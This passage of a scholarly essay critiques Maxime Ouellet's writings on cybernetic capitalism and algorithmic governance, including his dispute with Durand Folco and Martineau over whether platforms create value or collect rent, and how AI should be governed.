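Hayek's market resembles a neural network, but the resemblance does not show that one led to the other. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published their mathematical model of neurons in 1943, two years before Hayek's article on knowledge. Ouellet's two articles omit a more direct link. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who introduced an early learning network called the perceptron, cited *The Sensory Order*, Hayek's book on how the brain classifies sensations. The citation shows that Rosenblatt knew Hayek's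 theory of the mind, but not that he modelled his network on a market, let alone that companies adopted neural networks half a century later because they resembled one.

Ouellet also complicates his own scheme. He writes that technocrats in Simon's tradition took from Hayek the argument against the perfectly rational actor, while mainstream economists took the idea of the market as a machine and began programming it. One of those economists, Alvin Roth, shared the 2012 Nobel prize in economics for work on market design. If Hayek's ideas were useful to both Simon's followers and the builders of neural networks, they cannot explain why neural networks won.

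The dates do not fit the scheme well either. Rosenblatt worked in the heyday of the hierarchical corporation, and researchers revived neural networks in the 1980s, before Google or Facebook existed. Ouellet himself gives a simpler explanation, which is that neural networks needed more data and computing power than researchers had until the 1990s, and the large digital companies later acquired both. This also gives him a firmer argument about power, for which he borrows the Canadian economist Harold Innis's phrase "monopoly of knowledge". University researchers, including those in Montreal, work with the digital giants because the giants own the machines and the data. This causal claim can be tested against budgets and contracts.

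### Language and code

Ouellet thinks both kinds of AI reduce language to code. A language such as French belongs to people with a common history. Its words have connotations, and its speakers can use it to argue about what those words mean or ought to mean. Code is a series of fixed operations on defined elements. Drawing on Clarisse Herrenschmidt, a historian of writing, Ouellet argues that code cannot be used to explain itself in this way because it ultimately consists of numbers. For example, a judge and a tenant can disagree about whether a rent is "fair", but someone has to give the word a definite value before a program can use it.

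For the same reason, he objects to the name "symbolic AI". He uses "symbol" for something open to interpretation and "sign" for something that only denotes, and he thinks computers handle only signs. Ouellet compares the change to Marx's account of labour. Just as capitalism treats baking and weaving as amounts of working time, platforms treat particular languages as data they can process and sell. How widely a message circulates then matters more than its truth or content.

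His point about self-explanation is too strong. In the same *Cahiers Société* article, he describes Alan Turing's universal machine, which can reproduce the calculations of any other such machine from a description of it. Programmers also routinely use a programming language to write the software that translates it. But code does lack a community of speakers with a world in common, which was Freitag's original concern.

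Large language models pose a greater difficulty. Ouellet published both articles before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. His introduction to the *tic&société* issue also covers a study by Samuel Cossette of "argumentation mining", in which software detects the structure of arguments in a text. Cossette concluded that human language went far beyond what computers could process. That is no longer true, since anyone can now question a chatbot in French about the connotations of a French word and dispute the answer.

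Ouellet could reply that the model still calculates with numbers and has no part in the world its words refer to. This view of meaning is defensible, but the description of algorithmic power that he takes from Rouvroy still does not fit chatbots, which influence people through sentences they understand and little through meaningless signals and reflexes. Freitag's criticism of McLuhan is more useful to Ouellet here, because a company that sells a language model owns a means of expression that other people come to depend on.

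### Disasters and the fear of catastrophe

*Capitalisme cybernétique et gouvernance algorithmique à l'ère de l'Anthropocène* (2020) applies Ouellet's theory to the environment in the Anthropocene, a proposed name for the period in which human activity has reshaped the planet. He argues that cybernetic capitalism blurs the boundary between living and non-living things, and that algorithmic governance is presented as a way to manage environmental problems in real time while it also creates new ways to make capital grow. One of his examples, in *Cahiers Société*, is a World Bank initiative that uses large amounts of data to help populations withstand natural disasters. He criticizes such projects for addressing the effects of problems rather than their causes.

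A flood warning saves lives whatever caused the flood, so the complaint holds only where governments offer real-time management as a substitute for cutting emissions. Computing can also help identify causes, as when climate scientists use physics-based computer models to work out how much of the warming comes from human activity.

Ouellet says little in these texts about the fear that AI could destroy humanity. His introduction summarises an article by Frédérick Bruneault and Andréane Sabourin Laflamme, who trace that fear to the belief that technology develops on its own. In his own article, Ouellet calls the replacement of humans by machines hypothetical and turns to the insecure work that digital companies already offer. But someone could fear AI without believing that technology develops on its own, because they expect companies to lose control of it when competition prevents any of them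 from slowing down. This reasoning is close to Ouellet's own picture of a capitalism that develops blindly.

### Induction and mathematical proof

Ouellet claims that machine learning is "purely inductive", an attempt to explain reality without theories or hypotheses. He cites a 2008 *Wired* article in which the magazine's editor, Chris Anderson, declared that the abundance of data had made the scientific method obsolete. Modern scientists had proposed hypotheses about causes and tested their consequences, whereas Big Data provides correlations to act on.

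Ouellet returned to AI in 2024 with the article *Penser politiquement les mutations du capitalisme à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle*, published in the same issue as de Grosbois's, and a long review essay, *Misère de la théorie critique des algorithmes*. In the essay, he still attributes to neural networks a "naive empiricism" for which causes no longer matter. He is partly reporting other people's ambitions, but he also writes in his own voice that algorithmic governance marks the shift from testing hypotheses to pure induction.

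This was never an accurate description of the method, because engineers choose the structure of the network, the examples and the measure of error before training starts. They have to make these choices because two programs can fit the same past cases perfectly and disagree about the next one. In the housing example, the city assumes that future tenants will behave as similar tenants did in the past, a hypothesis that a rise in rents could make false.

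Recent mathematics is a harder test. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a result the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each with three ways to satisfy it, can all be satisfied at once. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Fortnow reported that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

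No number of solved examples could have settled the question, because the hypothesis covered problems of every size. The AI learned from data but produced a deduction, which contradicts the idea that neural networks can yield only correlations. The result also contradicts the idea that they make theory unnecessary, since many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis and have now lost that support. It also conflicts with Ouellet's history, which assigns symbolic AI and neural networks to successive forms of the corporation. Proof checkers belong to the symbolic tradition of explicit rules, in which Simon helped write a program that proved theorems of logic in 1956, and mathematicians now use them together with neural networks.

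The proof does not affect what Ouellet says about government. An AI that can prove a theorem about 3-SAT may still give a city only a correlation between addresses and unpaid rent, and officials may act on that correlation without asking about causes.

He also claims that automated knowledge leaves no use for the critical, synthetic and historical side of science. Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, gave this some support in a September 2026 declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They objected that AI companies were harming the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark, and argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. But they accepted that AI can solve major problems, and they objected to the companies' aims, not to the logic of machine learning. Fortnow reported that researchers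 posted simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days, so in that case the machine's answer gave people something to understand. Whether mathematicians keep doing such work will depend partly on whether universities and companies still pay them for it.

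## The dispute over Le Capital algorithmique and AI ethics

Jonathan Durand Folco, who teaches social innovation at Saint Paul University in Ottawa, and Jonathan Martineau, of Concordia University in Montreal, published *Le Capital algorithmique* with Écosociété in 2023. They are closer to Ouellet than to most writers on AI. They share a publisher with him and cite his 2016 book on Silicon Valley's ideology. His frequent co-author Éric Martin also wrote the magazine article *ChatGPT* with them (Martin, Mussi and colleagues, 2024). Ouellet nevertheless reviewed the book harshly in the journal *Philosophiques* in spring 2024. The title of his essay echoes *The Poverty of Philosophy*, Marx's attack on the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon.

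### A new stage of capitalism

The book argues in twenty theses that AI and recent changes in capitalism can only be understood together. In *Understanding a new age of algorithmic capital*, Durand Folco and Martineau (2024) hold that a new stage of capitalism has emerged over the past 15 to 20 years, first building on neoliberalism and then superseding it. Following the philosopher Nancy Fraser, they regard capitalism as a whole social order, in which production for profit depends on nature, public authorities and the largely unpaid work of raising children and running a home. They therefore look for the effects of algorithms in all of these.

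*The AI Fix?* (Martineau and Durand Folco, 2023) traces the change to two developments. Silicon Valley companies learned to make money from personal data while machine learning was improving, and the crash of 2007–08 damaged an already exhausted financial model. Central banks then bought bonds on a huge scale, which encouraged investors to seek higher returns in technology. Technology companies outgrew banks and oil companies, and firms in other industries adopted their methods. In *Des logiques algorithmiques au service du capital et contre la démocratie*, Berthier's (2024) interview with Martineau and Durand Folco, Durand Folco explained that companies earn money from data directly and also use it to train AI.

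Martineau and Durand Folco want accounts of AI to include labour. In *Les quatre moments du travail à l'ère du capital algorithmique* (2023), they count among the workers behind AI the Congolese miners who dig coltan for electronic components, the people who assemble phones in Foxconn's Shenzhen factories, and the click workers who label data for algorithms. They report median earnings of less than two dollars an hour on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks.

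### Ouellet's objections

Ouellet objects that the book has no critical theory of technology, exaggerates what is new, and is philosophically weak. Durand Folco and Martineau do not appear to have published a reply, but their articles and interviews answer several of his points.

Ouellet borrows a classification of views on technology from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg. Some people think technology is neutral, either because it advances by itself towards progress or because everything depends on how people use it. Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul thought modern technology carries values of its own and turns the world into a stock of resources. Critical theorists agree that it carries values but trace them to capitalist society. Ouellet thinks Durand Folco and Martineau end up treating AI as neutral, because they write that the problem is the capitalist relation surrounding AI, not AI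 itself.

That sentence is weak evidence. In *The AI Fix?*, Martineau and Durand Folco quote with approval the researcher Kate Crawford's view that AI systems are "ultimately designed to serve existing dominant interests". Durand Folco also told Berthier that algorithms are not neutral, though he was talking about prejudice in the training data, a narrower point than Ouellet's. Martineau and Durand Folco even criticise Fraser for overlooking technology. But they correct this by adding technology to the conditions that capitalism cannot do without, which leaves open how far AI could serve other purposes in a different society. Ouellet is right that they lack the kind of theory he wants, but he is wrong to infer that they consider AI neutral.

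Ouellet's argument about the historian Lewis Mumford is stronger. Ouellet says *Le Capital algorithmique* dismisses Mumford as a technological determinist. But Mumford argued that the first great machine was a social hierarchy, which built the Egyptian pyramids with rudimentary tools. On this view, people organised society like a machine long before they had powerful machines, which is close to the opposite of technological determinism.

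Ouellet's second objection is historical. He points out that the economist Thorstein Veblen had already described in 1904 how corporations grew rich on intangible assets such as patents and brands. Marketers developed techniques for tracking consumers after the Second World War. Ouellet also cites Matthieu Montalban and colleagues, economists of the regulation school, which studies how institutions such as wage bargaining and monetary rules stabilise capitalism for a time. They concluded that platforms grew out of the finance-led economy and accelerated its existing tendencies. This conclusion is awkward for Durand Folco and Martineau, who use the same school's concepts to argue that a new "regime of accumulation" has begun.

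Ouellet is less careful when he attributes to them the idea that algorithms appeared in 2007, and replies that they go back to the ninth century. Their articles date a stage of capitalism, not the invention of the algorithm. He is more accurate in reporting that they think algorithms have replaced finance as the basis of accumulation. In *Bienvenue au royaume du capital algorithmique*, Durand Folco (2022) writes that accumulation no longer rests primarily on finance. *The AI Fix?* makes the more qualified claim that the crash did not end financialisation, but that an algorithmic logic is "gradually replacing" the financial one.

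Ouellet also sees a break in 2008. He writes that intellectual property drove the digital economy until the crash, after which personal data became the new source of financial value. The two sides therefore agree on much of what happened but disagree about whether it amounts to a new regime. Durand Folco and Martineau make a weak argument for a new regime. They point to technology companies' rise in the rankings by stock-market value, but investors set that value, so it can hardly show that finance has lost its leading role.

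Ouellet's philosophical objection is that *Le Capital algorithmique* reduces neoliberalism to a programme of free trade, privatisation and deregulation. If neoliberalism is Hayek's idea of the market as an information system, then algorithms fulfil it rather than supersede it. Ouellet adds that the book neglects language. He also compares its authors to Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and argues that they worry more about the individual's loss of autonomy than about a society's loss of the capacity to create its own institutions.

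The comparison with Zuboff is unfair, since Martineau and Durand Folco criticise her for leaving out workers and for going little further than a liberal defence of privacy. In the interview with Berthier, Durand Folco says that a living democracy needs shared meanings, and Martineau asks whether citizens control which behaviour algorithms encourage. Ouellet has the same concerns but expresses them less plainly. He also rejects Martineau and Durand Folco's "holistic" approach as undialectical, though Blais had made nearly the same criticism of him in 2017.

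### One advertisement, two accounts

A single sale can illustrate the economic disagreement. Suppose a bicycle maker pays a social network $100 to advertise to people who are likely to want a bicycle. The network shows the advertisement to Julie, among others, because she posts photographs of her rides and rates cycling shops.

Martineau and Durand Folco follow the sociologist Antonio Casilli in saying that activity like Julie's helps the network in three ways. Her posts and ratings supply and sort the content that keeps other users on the site. Her data help the network sell advertisements or attract investment. Her photographs can also train image-recognition software. They conclude that she produces economic value and that it "can be useful" to regard this activity as labour, even if she enjoys it. On their account, the $100 pays for a prediction about buyers, which Julie helped to make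 without pay.

Ouellet replies that in Marx's theory only wage labour produces surplus value, the part of value that goes to the employer. He adds that data have no value in Marx's sense, because copying them takes almost no time, though they can still have a price. The $100 comes from the surplus value that the bicycle maker's workers produced, and the network gets this money because it controls access to Julie's profile. Ouellet calls this income rent, a payment the owner of something can demand for access to it.

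He then explains how such payments turn data into an intangible asset. Suppose the network expects to earn $100 a year from this advertiser, with no costs, and investors want a 5 per cent return. They will pay $100 ÷ 0.05, or $2,000, for the right to that income. If they then expect $150 a year, the price rises at once to $3,000, although nobody has done more work.

| | Martineau and Durand Folco | Ouellet |
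|---|---|---|
| What Julie does online | Unpaid labour that produces value | Activity that yields data but no value |
| What the network sells | A prediction made from users' data | Access to profiles that it controls |
| Where the $100 comes from | Partly from value that users produced | From value that the bicycle workers produced |

Ouellet argues that the authors confuse the creation of value with its appropriation. He quotes the passage on users' labour from their article almost word for word, but they also write in it that platforms leave the production of value to others and then try to capture it. They call rent a very important part of the platform economy and object to theories of rent that play down labour. Their real disagreement with Ouellet is over whether Julie is one of the producers.

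In his argument about copying, Ouellet mistakenly writes that a commodity's value represents the time needed to reproduce labour power. For Marx, that time determines the value of the worker's labour power and hence, roughly, the wage. Ouellet needs the usual definition of a commodity's value, the labour time normally required to produce it. With that correction, the argument works well for software, since a second copy takes almost no labour to produce. It works less well for Julie's data, because the advertiser wants to know what she is interested in this week, which a copy of last year's profile won't show.

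A stronger argument for Ouellet's side is that in Marx's theory value depends on competition. The firm that kept its old machine lost half the value of its output because its rivals worked faster. Julie loses nothing if she takes twice as long as others to write a post, so no social standard applies to her time. The argument is weaker for professional video makers, who compete for viewers and sometimes receive a share of advertising revenue.

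Ouellet's concept of rent is also too broad. He applies it to cloud computing, but a company that runs data centres employs people and wears out machines to supply a service. A monopoly may let it overcharge, and the excess would be rent. The same is true of a company that sells an AI system to do the bicycle maker's bookkeeping.

The network's accounts show the same $100 in either case, so neither side can use them to settle the matter. But the choice of interpretation affects what people might demand. If Julie is working, she can ask for pay, as volunteers who ran AOL's online communities did. If the network is collecting rent, governments can tax it or break up the monopoly. These demands are compatible, and Durand Folco already sees promise in antitrust action.

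### Intangible assets and investors' hopes

According to Ouellet, intangible assets make up 95 per cent of the value of the five largest listed companies, which he identifies as Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. He takes the figure from "Intangible Capital", a 2022 book chapter by Dick Bryan, Michael Rafferty and Duncan Wigan. Analysts usually calculate such figures by subtracting a company's physical and financial assets from its stock-market value. The remainder includes patents, brands and data, but also investors' optimism. The figure therefore supports Ouellet's claim that these companies depend on expectations of future income, but does not show how much of that income comes from data. It also predates most of the recent boom in building data centres, which are physical assets.

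Ouellet goes further and argues that the excitement about Big Data and generative AI is a story the financial community produces to sustain hope that future revenue will justify the investment. He follows the economist André Orléan, who argues that investors need a shared interpretation of the future before they can agree on a price. In the example above, a story that raises the expected income from $100 to $150 makes the asset's owners richer before any extra income arrives.

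Recent economic figures partly support him. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US gross domestic product by about 0.3 per cent, and that the stock-market boom brought the total to about 0.6 per cent. He found the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Most of the benefit so far has thus come from spending on AI and rising share prices, as one would expect if investors were paying for future gains.

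But AI's abilities have improved too much for the excitement to be only a story. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that its new model Claude Fable 5.2, run at high effort, succeeded on 41.3 per cent. Investors' hopes may have funded that progress, but they don't affect whether a client would accept the work.

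The index does not show that AI companies will earn enough to repay their investors, since competition could push prices down even if the work is good. Many investors in Britain's railway boom of the 1840s lost their money, but the country kept the railways. Ouellet could be right about share prices and wrong about the technology, and his essay does not separate the two questions.

The same result is a problem for Martineau and Durand Folco's 2023 claim that more algorithms would always require more people to train and supervise them. Developers still pay people for this work, but an agent that can complete about two projects in five to a professional's standard also competes with the freelancers Martineau and Durand Folco thought would always be needed.

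### Ethics, transparency and protective institutions

Ouellet's views on governing AI start from his claim that technology is not neutral. In his 2021 article for *tic&société*, he follows Harold Innis in arguing that a medium of communication helps form the categories people think in before they decide how to use it. In the review, he adds that the need to make capital grow has shaped the design of AI, which he calls a specifically capitalist technology.

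The claim is convincing for some systems. A news feed built to keep people watching will go on doing so under public ownership until somebody changes its goal. The claim is less convincing for AI in general, because a technology's origin does not fix its later uses. The internet grew out of an American military network, yet volunteers used it to build Wikipedia. Ouellet seems to accept this when he ends the 2021 article by hoping that societies can turn communication technologies back into instruments and subject them to common norms, which is much the same as what Durand Folco and Martineau want.

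Ouellet thinks rules that make algorithms more transparent are necessary but insufficient. He sees them as part of a liberal criticism that defends privacy and consumer choice in order to reform capitalism. Even if users knew exactly how a feed chose its advertisements, the company running it would still have to sell advertising.

Ouellet is harsher about Durand Folco and Martineau's proposal for an "ethics of virtue" to support collective resistance. He mocks them for becoming "experts in transcendence" who find their principles among activists. He relies on an essay in which Castoriadis argued that the popularity of ethics hides a deeper crisis, the loss of the shared meanings that let people act together politically. On this view, asking each engineer to behave well would do little to make up for citizens losing the ability to decide what AI is for.

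This describes corporate ethics better than it describes the book. In 2022 Durand Folco had already dismissed declarations on responsible AI as virtuous but without practical effect. He and Martineau also propose "technosobriety", which means keeping equipment longer and giving up digital technology where it is not essential. They want citizens to choose the remaining uses democratically. Ouellet acknowledges the proposal and sees it as a form of degrowth, which fits his own doubts about endless technical development.

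Ouellet proposes instead that each society base institutions on its own norms that could protect it from "technocapitalism". He cites an essay by Fraser on Marx and Karl Polanyi, the economic historian who described how societies defended themselves against unregulated markets, for example with factory laws. The idea is attractive, but Ouellet does not say what these institutions would forbid, who would run them or how they would deal with a company based abroad. Durand Folco was more specific when he told Berthier that people should go on making decisions that greatly affect someone's life, such as those on loans, welfare benefits and visas, as well as decisions whose reasoning nobody can explain.

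Canada's online news law shows why such details matter. Parliament passed it in 2023 to make large platforms pay news organisations. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, while Google agreed to pay about 100 million Canadian dollars a year. Parliament had acted on the kind of norm Ouellet has in mind, that a democracy needs a working press, but the result depended on how much each company had to lose by dropping news.

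Regulation can also restore some of what Ouellet fears losing. Since September 2023, Quebec law has required organisations to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated. A family that software ranked too low for a subsidised flat could ask for the main reasons and put its case to an employee who can review the decision. This gives the family something to dispute, which control takes away in Freitag's distinction between power and control. But a city can avoid the rule by having a clerk approve every ranking, and Durand Folco warns that human judgement is already becoming a rubber stamp. Legislators could close this gap by requiring a real review.

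They would still need ethics to decide which decisions deserve that protection. A society's existing norms cannot settle the question alone, since some of them may be unjust. If most residents of a city wanted to keep newcomers out of subsidised housing, an institution that followed local norms might adopt that preference as a rule. Critical theorists can object that the exclusion violates the city's own ideal of equality, but only if the city professes one. Otherwise the newcomers need a principle that does not depend on what residents already believe.
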